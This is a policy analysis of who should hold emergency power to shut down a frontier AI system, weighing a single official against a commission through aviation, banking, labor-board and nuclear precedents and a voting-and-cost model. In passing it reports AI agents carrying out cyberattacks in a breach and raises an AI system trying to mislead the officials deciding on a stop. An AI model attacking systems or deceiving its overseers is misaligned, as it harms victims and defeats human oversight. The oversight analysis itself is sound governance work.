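California's expert panel would let state officials order an immediate shutdown only when the company has refused to contain a system that has gone wrong. This limit is sensible, because OpenAI's own staff could act much sooner in July than any official could have. But it is hard to define refusal. A company that says it needs six more hours to investigate has neither complied nor refused, so a statute would need a deadline after which delay counts as refusal.

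The panel's four members were former White House science office head Alondra Nelson, Stanford professor Rob Reich, former White House digital chief Jason Goldman, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. CalMatters reports that they also recommended requiring developers to show they can shut down a model in an emergency, and cutting the time limit for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter limit would do more to make a stop power effective than any choice of holder, because an official who hears of an incident after two weeks is too late to stop it.

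CalMatters describes the holder of the stop power only as "state officials". The director of the state's Office of Emergency Services would be one natural choice, because that office already receives reports of critical AI incidents under California law. The governor and the attorney general would be others. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the panel reported. If he also held the stop power, the company could claim that he was using a shutdown to pressure a defendant.

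No bill had followed by the start of December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". Federal legislation could complicate that. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would not cover a shutdown power, though it might cover the 48-hour reporting rule. Representative Trahan's November outline would instead keep more protective state laws.

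### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a longer history of giving one official the power to stop operations. Under federal law, the administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may issue an order immediately and without notice if they believe an emergency affects air safety. The administrator does not need to hold a vote, consult anyone or prove that an accident has already happened. On paper, this power is faster than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

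On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and on November 7 it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House transportation committee made that estimate public a year later.

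On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union's regulator did so on March 12. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said his agency's review had found no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded it on the morning of March 13. That afternoon President Trump announced that the United States would do the same, and Elwell issued an emergency order later that day. The order cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data, which pointed to similarities with an earlier 737 MAX crash.

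Elwell had the fastest legal power, but he used it only three days after the second crash and more than four months after the first. Almost all of that time went into deciding. He needed no quorum, and airlines could carry out the order as soon as the planes in the air had landed. He waited because he and his agency wanted stronger evidence. This was defensible in one sense, because investigators had hardly begun to examine the second crash on March 12. But foreign regulators with the same limited facts grounded the planes first and investigated afterwards. How quickly the power was used depended on how its holder weighed the risk of failing to ground unsafe planes against the risk of grounding safe ones, and the law gave no guidance about that.

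The 2018 decision was the worse failure, because the second crash would not have happened if the FAA had grounded the planes after the first. The agency had its own estimate of the risk by December and chose to manage that risk with pilot instructions and a future software update. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice in June 2026, when they traced the suspicious scanning to a test and let the test continue. In both cases, people who could have stopped the activity believed they understood the fault well enough to let it continue.

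The announcement also made it unclear who was responsible. The law gave the decision to the administrator, but the president announced it, a day after the administrator had said there was no case for it. Elwell may have changed his mind only because of the new data, as the order suggests. Outsiders cannot be sure, because he would have issued the same order if the White House had told him to.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA lifted it on November 18, 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had approved new pilot training. An emergency order with no end date can be justified in lasting that long if the fault takes that long to repair.

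### Whether one person should decide

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, October 2026) warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave three things dangerously unclear: who can use them, what they shut off, and when using them is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act settles only the first. Its July text leaves doubt about training runs, internal tests and new models, and its trigger depends on contestable judgments about what an AI system intended. Giving the power to one secretary leaves that person to resolve these doubts, probably in a hurry and under pressure from a company's lawyers.

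The first argument for a single head is speed. Lutnick acted three days after Fable's release, and Anthropic removed the models within hours of his letter. A commission might have needed longer just to agree on what the Amazon report meant. But the 737 MAX case shows that one official can also wait for months. Reluctance, bad information and misplaced confidence can delay one person as easily as a commission of five, so the advantage is smaller than supporters tend to assume.

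A single head also gives Congress and the public one person to blame. This worked only in part in 2026. Lutnick signed the letter, so nobody doubted who had given the order, but his reasons were harder to establish. On June 18 members of Congress had to ask Commerce what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing among advanced models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, and said the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. A statute that gives one head this power should require that person to put the reasons in writing with the order or very soon afterwards.

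Critics worry most about misuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that the law was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also feared that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* worries that, after the June order, the government might use a kill switch whenever anyone reports a vulnerability.

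Thierer's doubt about speed fits the Hugging Face timeline, in which the attack was over before anyone knew whose models were responsible. His point about misuse is harder to use against the AI Kill Switch Act, because in the clearest example of a disputed shutdown, Lutnick used an existing export law that required no incident, no proportionality and no report to Congress on a shutdown. Rejecting the bill would leave that power in place. This favors a narrow statute over no statute, provided that the statute also prevents the use of export law to order shutdowns.

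The bill's published text is stamped July 13, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The breach therefore cannot explain why Lieu and his co-sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran, had the bill drafted, though it may explain when they introduced it. This counts against the concerns, which Reason also relays, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

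Some critics of the June order support such a power. Anthropic repeated in its statement on the order that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay earlier in June, with safeguards against political favoritism. A company has an obvious interest in asking for process, but if the companies subject to a stop power accept it in principle, a drafter has more freedom to argue about conditions. Martijn Rasser makes the same kind of criticism from a security perspective in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), arguing that the country lacks both a standard way to evaluate the risks of advanced models and proportionate remedies, so officials fall back on blunt tools.

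Pressure can push a single agency head toward stopping a facility or away from it. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused, so a secretary may be tempted to stop a facility after an alarming headline to show firmness. A large company can push the other way by warning of lost jobs, a falling share price or an advantage for China. The president can fire a cabinet secretary, who usually also has a political career to consider. When several members share the decision, a lobbyist or an angry president has to sway more than one of them.

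The choice of department also matters, because each has other work that can distort the decision. Federal law charges the Department of Commerce with promoting American commerce, which might make its secretary slow to halt a leading exporter, though the June order shows that this bias does not always decide the outcome. The FAA had a similar conflict, because it had a duty to promote air travel as well as to keep it safe. Congress removed promotion from the agency's main mission in 1996, after a ValuJet crash that killed 110 people. That change did not by itself make the FAA quick to act, as its 737 MAX decisions showed more than twenty years later.

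Homeland Security has a different conflict, because CISA depends heavily on companies voluntarily telling it about intrusions, and a company may say less to an agency that can shut down its product. The department would also have to borrow much of its expertise, since the federal government's main testers of advanced models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary, but nothing requires the people who tested the model to give their own view. A drafter who keeps the power with one secretary could require the center to file a short written assessment before the order, or within a day after it if there isn't time. The secretary could still overrule the specialists, but would have to do so on the record.

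## Giving the power to a multi-member commission

A commission can order fewer needless shutdowns and miss fewer necessary ones than a single official, because one member's panic or complacency does not decide the outcome. The benefit is largest when members judge the evidence separately and every seat is filled. It can disappear if the harm grows quickly while they assemble and vote.

### What a vote does to each mistake

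Suppose a commission has n members and halts a facility when at least k of them vote to stop. If each member votes to stop with probability p, and no member's vote affects another's, the chance of a stop is:

P(stop) = Σ (n choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. In a commission of five there are ten ways to pick three members, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five.

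Suppose a commission has five members who are each right 80 percent of the time, like the single official in the earlier cost example. In a real emergency, each member has an 80 percent chance of voting to stop the facility. The chance that exactly three do so is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5 percent. The chance is 41.0 percent for exactly four and 32.8 percent for all five, so a commission that needs at least three votes stops the facility in 94.2 percent of real emergencies. In a false alarm, each member has a 20 percent chance of voting to stop, and the same calculation gives a 5.8 percent chance that the commission stops the facility.

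| Votes needed out of five | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring more votes to stop a facility makes wrongful stops less likely, but it also makes it more likely that necessary stops are missed. Compared with a single official, though, a simple majority of five cuts the rate of each error from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

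The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this effect for juries in 1785, and it reverses when members are more likely to be wrong than right. If a plausible but mistaken explanation leaves each member with a 40 percent chance of voting for a warranted stop, a majority of five votes for it 32 percent of the time. Adding four people as confident as the FAA's officials in 2018 or OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 would not have prevented either mistake.

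### Shared evidence, deference and empty seats

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that members judge independently. Members of an AI commission would mostly read the same staff briefing, which might rest on the same company's logs. Suppose all members follow the briefing in half of all alarms and judge independently in the rest, and the briefing is right 80 percent of the time. The commission would then shut down the facility in 87 percent of real emergencies and 13 percent of false alarms. If members always followed the briefing, five would be no more accurate than one.

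Deference to the chair has a similar effect. If one member always copies the chair, a three-vote rule stops 90 percent of real emergencies. If two members do, the chair always has three votes and decides alone, though the public may mistake the majority vote for a check. A drafter can limit this by having members record a provisional vote before they hear from the chair, and by giving them at least one assessment from outside the commission's staff.

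Vacancies can make a commission more cautious than Congress intended. If the law requires three votes however many members are in office, two vacancies on a five-member commission mean that all three remaining members must agree. They would order a stop in only 51 percent of real emergencies (0.8³) and less than 1 percent of false alarms. If the law instead sets a quorum of three and lets a majority of those taking part decide, two votes are enough, and the commission would order a stop in 90 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false alarms.

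### The price of waiting for a vote

The earlier cost formula can weigh this accuracy against delay. The invented inputs are the same, including harm of $50 million an hour until the stop order is issued. The official takes two hours to issue it, and each commission takes 24.

| Holder | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms stopped | Expected loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 20% | $298 million |
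| Five independent members, three votes needed | 94% | 6% | $197 million |
| Same, but a shared briefing settles half of all votes | 87% | 13% | $292 million |
| Same, but two members always copy the chair | 80% | 20% | $386 million |
| Two seats empty, three votes needed | 51% | 0.8% | $553 million |
| Two seats empty, two votes needed | 90% | 10% | $258 million |

The independent commission loses $58 million to missed stops, $26 million to wrongful stops and $113 million to delay. The official loses little to delay but $290 million to missed and wrongful stops, so the commission's total loss is lower even though it takes twelve times as long. That would remain true as long as a vote took less than about 45 hours.

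The commission becomes the worse choice once harm exceeds roughly $98 million an hour, because its extra 22 hours of delay then cost more than its better judgment saves. Even at the original rate of harm, the commission loses nearly all of its advantage if its members share a briefing in half of all cases.

A commission also has an advantage when most alarms are false. A single official becomes worse than having no stop power when only one alarm in a hundred is real. At that rate, an independent commission's expected loss would be about $46 million per alarm, compared with $100 million if nobody ever ordered a stop.

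Much of the 24 hours comes from procedures that Congress can change. The Government in the Sunshine Act normally requires federal commissions to give a week's public notice of a meeting. A majority can vote to shorten the notice, and commissions also decide many matters by written vote without meeting. A statute could expressly allow members to vote on an emergency stop by secure message. If they could vote within two hours and remained just as accurate, the expected loss would fall to $93 million.

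### Experiments with student committees

The economist Alan Blinder came away from his time as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board thinking that committees "tend to be inertial". Blinder and Morgan tested that belief in two experiments, which compared the decisions students made alone with those the same students made in groups of five (*Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, 2000; published in a journal in 2005).

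The first experiment used 20 groups, mostly of Princeton undergraduates. A computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 percent of one color. Players drew balls one at a time and stopped when they were ready to guess which color had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw after the change.

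On average, groups waited 6.6 draws after the change and individuals waited 6.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Groups guessed correctly 89.3 percent of the time and individuals 84.3 percent. In the second experiment, 20 groups set interest rates in a simulated economy after a hidden shock. Groups' first rate change was in the wrong direction 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for individuals, and again groups did not wait for more data than individuals did.

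But the experiments measured speed in draws and simulated quarters, and players could take as long as they liked. Blinder and Morgan did not time them systematically, but were "quite certain" that groups took longer in real time. Their result counts against the idea that committees insist on more evidence before acting, but it does not suggest that a commission could issue a stop order as quickly as one official could.

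The urn experiment also shows how much shared evidence reduces the accuracy gained by voting. If five people who were each right 84.3 percent of the time had judged independently, a majority would have been right about 97 percent of the time. The groups, whose members all saw the same draws, were right 89.3 percent of the time, so they achieved about two-fifths of the gain that independent judgment would have produced.

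In the cost model, that smaller gain would not justify a day's delay. If the share of correct guesses is treated as the chance of handling any alarm correctly, an official as accurate as the lone students would have an expected loss of $236 million when deciding after two hours, and a commission as accurate as the groups would have an expected loss of $262 million when deciding after 24 hours. The commission would have to vote within about 18 hours to do better than the official. The comparison is loose because the students guessed which change had happened, while an official decides whether to act at all.

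Voting rules mattered much less than the formula predicts. Half of the group rounds required three of five votes and half required all five, but the groups were right 89.2 percent of the time under majority rule and 89.5 percent under unanimity. Blinder and Morgan saw that once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always agreed at once. A unanimity rule might therefore block fewer warranted stops than the table suggests, but it would also be a weaker check, because the last members to vote would often go along with the others out of courtesy.

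To study the effect of a chair, Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. In about half of the sessions, the student who had scored highest alone became the leader, who reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. Groups again outscored individuals, 86.6 points to 81.1. Groups with a leader did no better and were no faster than groups without one. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, so a drafter has little reason to add seats to improve accuracy.

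This finding is weak evidence about a chair who can act alone, because the student leaders had no such power. Blinder and Morgan limited the result to problems that have to be worked out, and joked that they would not send out army platoons without a commanding officer. They also warned that leadership might matter more in a crisis.

*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005), by researchers at the Bank of England, found a larger benefit from groups. In the study, 170 students from the London School of Economics played a similar game in 34 committees of five. Each student entered a preferred interest rate, and the computer applied the middle one. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Some of that gap reflects practice, since students played their first rounds alone while still learning the game. When they played alone again in the last four rounds,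 they averaged 51.

Committees were especially good at avoiding very low scores. Individual scores fell as low as several hundred points below zero, while only one committee score was negative, at −1.8. Part of the improvement came from outvoting bad players, and the rest apparently came from members watching one another's choices. This supports giving the stop power to a commission if the main fear is that a single official would act erratically.

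Discussion did not improve the committees' scores. Those that could discuss their decisions averaged 67 points and those that voted in silence averaged 69, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lombardelli and colleagues cautioned that discussion probably matters more in real policymaking, but the result makes voting by message look less risky. In a trial before the experiment, committees had gathered around one computer and drifted toward the view of whoever entered the votes, so the researchers gave the students separate computers.

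Students are a reasonable stand-in for officials in that both have to decide when noisy data justify a change of course. In other respects the experiments are too favorable to commissions. Every student was present and awake, wanted the same outcome and received fresh data on schedule. Commissioners might disagree about how much risk the public should bear, and a company or the AI system itself might be trying to mislead them. The students also faced no deadline. Lombardelli and colleagues cite a study of American foreign policy which found that close-knit groups under a strong leader could adopt decisions that most members opposed, especially under time pressure.

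### How two boards decided in one weekend

American bank regulators made a major collective decision in about two days in March 2023. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, after a run by depositors, most of whose money was above the $250,000 insurance limit. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The law allows a "systemic risk exception" if following that rule would seriously damage the economy or financial stability.

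Before regulators can use the exception, at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend it in writing. The treasury secretary must then consult the president and decide that the exception is necessary and would help.

All of this happened by the evening of Sunday, March 12, when New York also closed Signature Bank. Both boards voted unanimously, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception for both banks, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have all their money on Monday morning. That Sunday, six Federal Reserve governors also approved a new emergency lending program without dissent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Board Votes 2023* (2023).

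This shows that a vote, even with a high threshold, need not take weeks. But the regulators had advantages that an AI commission might lack. Both agencies had staff who already supervised banks and could get private data on withdrawals and cash from them over the weekend. The statute specified in advance who had to vote and on what question. Most banks were also closed until Monday, which gave the boards a pause and a deadline, whereas an AI facility runs all weekend. In the cost example, a commission that took 48 hours would have an expected loss of $310 million, slightly more than the single official's.

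The unanimous votes also suggest that commission members would judge with little independence. All six governors and all five FDIC directors supported the exception. If each of the eleven had judged independently and been right 80 percent of the time, all of them would have backed a warranted request only about 9 percent of the time. The case for acting may have been clear, but the members also relied on common evidence, because staff at the two agencies gathered information together and GAO reports that their managers passed the analysis to board members.

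It is harder to say whether the decision was right. GAO found that the decision probably helped prevent further instability, but could not separate its effect from that of the lending program announced at the same time. The FDIC estimates that protecting uninsured depositors cost $16.7 billion, which it recovered through a charge on other banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) warns that officials with broad emergency powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and that other banks might have withstood the pressure on their own. If so, the two boards acted too hastily, a mistake people usually expect from a single official.

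The voting requirements also failed to keep the power within its original purpose. Regulators used the exception five times in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, never for a bank that the FDIC had taken over. Two of those uses supported programs open to healthy banks. In 2010, Congress restricted the exception to failed banks under FDIC control. A stop power needs clear written limits even if several people must approve each order, because the same emergency can lead all of them to use it beyond its purpose.

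The two-thirds rule also suits a guarantee better than a stop order. In 2023, it required four votes on each board. If members judged independently and were each right 80 percent of the time, both boards would approve only about 66 percent of warranted requests. That caution makes sense when the government promises billions of dollars that it cannot easily take back. A halt to a training run is much easier to undo, so a similar threshold would give too much weight to avoiding a wrongful stop.

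### A board without a quorum

A commission can also lose its power to act if it has too few members. On January 27, 2025, President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers, workers and unions. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Two seats were already vacant, so her dismissal left two members, who could not lawfully decide cases. Courts briefly reinstated her in the spring, but otherwise the board had no quorum until the Senate confirmed two new members in December.

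The board's regional staff kept investigating complaints and holding union elections because they already had authority to do so. Contested cases that needed a board decision had to wait. A long delay is tolerable in most labor cases, but it would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop order.

The board had tried to prepare for an earlier shortage by delegating its powers to a group of three members in December 2007, when it expected to fall to two. One of the three soon left, and the remaining two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* that the group had needed to keep three members, so the two had lacked authority to decide those cases. A company that received a stop order from a commission with too few members could make the same argument and try to switch its machines back on.

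These two gaps alone left the labor board without a lawful quorum for about 37 of the 216 months from 2008 through 2025, or 17 percent of the time. In the cost example, where never stopping a facility loses $1 billion per alarm, the independent commission would be worse than the single official if it lacked a quorum more than about 13 percent of the time. The labor board may be an unusually bad case because the parties fight hard over its seats, but control over AI companies could become just as contentious.

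A president who wanted no AI facility stopped could also disable a commission by dismissing members and nominating no replacements, without ever publicly refusing an order. A fired commissioner's seat can stay empty until the Senate confirms somebody else, whereas an acting secretary takes over the powers of a fired department secretary. The Supreme Court has now removed most of commissioners' legal protection against dismissal.

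The statute can let members stay after their terms expire until successors arrive, and can let a majority of the members in office act, however few remain. Neither rule helps if the president dismisses every member, so the statute also needs to name someone to hold the stop power whenever the commission has no quorum.

### Sunstein's proposal for an AI commission

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, published a short outline of such an agency in September, *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). He proposes a commission with a chair and suggests five members. He argues that several members would deliberate more than a single head and bring more perspectives. He would also prefer the commission to be independent of the president, to reduce political pressure, though he acknowledges counterarguments.

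The commission would investigate companies, require regular disclosures, make rules and impose civil penalties. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also license AI companies or draw its funding from them. The commission might have to consult officials such as the defense secretary in some cases. He calls all of these ideas preliminary and tentative.

Sunstein would also let the commission issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably with court review. Under that wording, a catastrophic threat might justify an order even if it were months away. Federal law already lets agencies skip the usual public comment on a rule when they have good cause. Sunstein thinks the commission could use that exception in an emergency but prefers that Congress grant the power explicitly. Explicit authority would be much safer for a stop order, because the exception covers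 rulemaking, not orders to halt a single facility.

The commission's independence is the part of the plan least likely to survive. Sunstein thinks Congress probably can no longer create an independent AI commission, so he suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though nobody could enforce that promise. Without the promise, the commission would still offer several judgments instead of one, but its members would know that the president could fire them over a vote.

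The proposal has drawn little detailed response. The economist Robert Litan commented beneath the essay that he hoped people in both parties would read it and act on it, but he did not discuss the design. In March, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) had listed the choice between a commission and a single director as an open research question in *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026*, given the court decisions changing how agencies work. They also asked which features would best protect an agency's work when political leadership changes.

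Sunstein's case for deliberation is stronger for rules and licenses, which can take months, than for emergency orders. The student experiments support his view that several people judge better than one, though the gain was modest where members shared all their evidence. He does not specify in his outline whether an emergency order would need a majority vote or only the chair's signature, and he makes no provision for vacancies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, his main example of a multi-member agency, leaves emergencies to its chairman.

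## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule that the chairman acts in an emergency

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has five members who make policy by majority vote, but since October 1980 the chairman alone has held the commission's powers in an emergency. Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which has the force of law, established this rule after the accident at Three Mile Island. The rule is probably the closest federal model for an AI commission whose chair could order a halt without waiting for a vote. A long dispute over its use in 2011 exposed several gaps that a drafter can avoid.

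### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, part of the cooling system failed at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and operators who misread the plant's condition cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted within hours.

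The NRC's most public failure came two days later, over what to tell people living nearby. On the morning of March 30, staff at its emergency center in Bethesda, Maryland, heard of a high radiation reading. They did not know that a helicopter had taken it directly above a vent on the plant, and they recommended an evacuation to state officials. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who was in Washington with other commissioners, instead advised Governor Dick Thornburgh to have people near the plant stay indoors. Around midday, after speaking with Hendrie again, Thornburgh urged pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, the second change in the advice in a few hours.

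President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the plant that day, and Denton became the main source of information for the governor and the press. Having one person in this role reduced the confusion, but that person was a career manager at the site, not the chairman.

The commission's legal structure made a clear response harder. Under the statute, available on GovInfo, every member had an equal say in all decisions, three members made a quorum, and a majority of those present decided. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a fact sheet and message to Congress, adds that the law barred the commission from delegating its emergency powers to any one member. When a governor asked for advice, no politically accountable person could answer for the agency until the commissioners had deliberated. The White House concluded that a committee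 should not manage the response to a nuclear emergency.

Three inquiries had meanwhile examined how the NRC was run. The Kemeny Commission, which Carter appointed, found that the NRC's chairman and other commissioners were unclear about their respective roles. A study that the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC found that no manager had real authority. Five equal commissioners dealt separately with office directors, who ran what the study called "independent fiefdoms". J. Dexter Peach, who ran GAO's energy and minerals division, told a Senate committee that GAO considered the NRC slow, indecisive and cautious in its first five years (Peach, 1980, *Statement of J. Dexter Peach*).

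Most of this criticism was about everyday management. Peach told the senators that GAO's report had not specifically dealt with the chairman's role in an emergency, although GAO agreed with the plan's emergency provisions. The argument for giving one person the emergency power therefore rested largely on a single accident, Three Mile Island. In its fact sheet, the administration called the question of whether the plan would have prevented that accident too speculative to answer, but promised a faster and clearer response to any future one.

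### Why Carter kept the commission

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five members with a single administrator inside the executive branch. GAO thought a single administrator would be best at setting goals and resolving issues efficiently, but also more likely to change nuclear policy abruptly. It considered a commission "clearly superior" for deciding policy. *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, overstates GAO's position when it says that the reviews before the plan generally reached the Kemeny Commission's conclusion.

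GAO also looked at splitting the NRC in two, with a commission to make policy and a separate agency under one administrator to apply it. Some of the people it consulted were interested, while others thought the extra agency was unnecessary. Carter's plan kept a single agency and got part of the same benefit by giving the chairman more power.

The Senate committee that reviewed the plan gave four reasons, quoted in the House committee's report, for keeping a commission of several members. A commission would shield decisions from party politics, its staggered terms would prevent sudden changes of policy, and discussion would lead to better-reasoned decisions. The senators also saw independent commissions as exercising power that belonged to Congress. Only the first reason has much bearing on an emergency, because an order to shut down one plant needs protection from political pressure but not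 a stable policy or a long discussion. The plan offered less of that protection because the president chooses which commissioner is chairman.

John Ahearne, who had replaced Hendrie as chairman, would have preferred a single head. He said so in a letter to the White House budget office in January 1980, but acknowledged that keeping the commission had wide support. In April he had to present senators with a statement from the commission's majority, *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, that he partly disagreed with. It included his colleagues' prediction that the plan would cause "friction and distrust". They feared that an outvoted chairman could still frustrate the other commissioners by controlling the staff and deciding what information his colleagues received. They also expected the president to gain influence over nuclear regulation, because the chairman would depend on him.

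The majority of commissioners asked for a right to take up any matter of agency business by majority vote, to check the chairman. But they accepted that he would "remain able to deal with emergencies as necessary", which was the point that mattered most for speed. Their acceptance is better evidence for the emergency rule than the White House's arguments, because they had lived through the accident and, since they stood to lose power, had every reason to defend voting. It may also explain why the emergency clause kept its gaps, since the argument in 1980 was mainly about appointments and access to information.

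### The March draft and the May amendment

Under the reorganization law of the time, a president could submit a plan that took effect unless the House or Senate voted it down. Only the president could amend the plan. Carter sent his plan to Congress on March 27, 1980, and replaced it with an amended version on May 5.

| Subject | March draft | May amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions that the emergency power overrides | Section 1, on the commission's functions | Sections 1 and 2, on the commission's functions and the chairman's |
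| Emergencies covered | One "at a particular facility", or one concerning licensed or regulated materials | One "concerning a particular facility or materials licensed or regulated" |
| Ordinary functions kept by the commission | Policy, rules and adjudications | The same, plus orders, with a majority vote to settle doubtful cases |
| Appointing the executive director, the senior staff manager | Chairman alone | Chairman proposes and the commission approves |
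| Keeping the other members informed in normal times | No express duty | Chairman must keep them "fully and currently informed" |
| Who may take a neglected safety problem directly to commissioners | Heads of offices | Any officer or employee |

Carter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (1980) explains the changes to appointments and the flow of information but does not mention the rewording of the emergency clause. An undated White House working draft, *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, as Amended* (1980), already has the new phrase about facilities, but its emergency power still overrides only section 1. The drafters apparently made the two changes at different times, which suggests that neither was accidental.

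Changing "at" to "concerning" widened the power. An emergency at a plant must already have reached it, but one concerning a plant could be a flood upstream or an armed group on its way there. The change also made it less clear what "licensed" modifies. In the March wording it described only the materials, but in the May wording it could also describe the facility. That reading would exclude a foreign plant, which became an issue in 2011.

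The other change weakened the commission's control over the chairman. Section 2 requires the chairman to follow the commission's individual regulatory decisions as well as its general policies. Because the opening words of the May text override section 2 in an emergency, a chairman could argue that only the commission's policy guidelines still bind him. Those words also make it doubtful that a majority could take back control of an emergency by using its new right under section 1 to settle unclear cases.

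On May 30, the House rejected a resolution to block the plan, and the plan took effect on October 1. The president's authority to submit such plans lapsed in 1984. Unless Congress revives it, a similar division of powers in an AI agency would need an ordinary statute.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the final plan, the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), sets out the emergency rule in four parts.

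Section 3(a) transfers to the chairman all of the commission's functions in a covered emergency. These include declaring the emergency, responding to it, issuing orders, deciding specific policies, and advising the public and civil authorities. The chairman gains only the powers the commission already had. He can order a licensed plant to shut down, because the commission can suspend a license or tell a plant to stop an activity, but he can only advise a governor to evacuate a town.

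The clause gives the emergency powers to the chairman personally, so he can use them even if vacancies have left the commission without a quorum. This advantage may have been unintended. A five-member AI commission with a clause like this would keep its stop power without a quorum, whereas the National Labor Relations Board lost its power to decide cases when it lacked one.

Section 3(b) lets the chairman delegate some or all of the emergency functions to another commissioner or to the staff. In March, the White House had described this as a way to cover a particular emergency in which the chairman was unavailable, but the text has no such limit. Delegation is optional, and if the chairman has delegated nothing and nobody can reach him, section 3 does not name a substitute.

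Section 3(c) requires the chairman to follow the commission's policy guidelines and, as far as conditions allow, to inform the other members of what he does. The commission therefore has its main influence before an emergency, when it approves plans for various kinds of accident. This works well for accidents that somebody has foreseen. When the guidelines do not cover an accident, the chairman decides what to do, because his emergency functions include "determining specific policies".

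Section 3(d) requires a "complete and timely" report to the commission after the emergency but sets no deadline. The duties to inform and to report apply only to the chairman or a commissioner acting for him. If he delegates the response to a staff member, as would be natural after Denton's success in 1979, the section does not specify who must report.

Section 3 also lets the chairman declare an emergency, but it does not define the term or require him to announce that he is using the power. Leaving the term undefined has some merit in nuclear safety, where the next accident may not resemble the last. But without an announcement, the other members may not know which rules apply.

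Section 3 also does not specify when an emergency ends. The chairman presumably decides, but he has a reason to wait, because he then loses his extra powers and his report falls due. A shutdown can also last long after the danger that led to it has passed. For example, the commission kept Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor closed until 1985.

It is just as unclear whether the other members can overrule the chairman during an emergency. The White House described the commission as the ultimate authority, and the members could try to adopt a new policy guideline mid-emergency. The chairman could reply that section 3 gives him "all the functions" until the emergency ends. The plant's operator would then have to choose between the chairman's order and his colleagues' contrary vote. An AI company facing a costly shutdown would almost certainly follow the vote and leave the dispute to a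 court. An AI statute should therefore specify that the chair's order binds the company until the commission formally lifts it.

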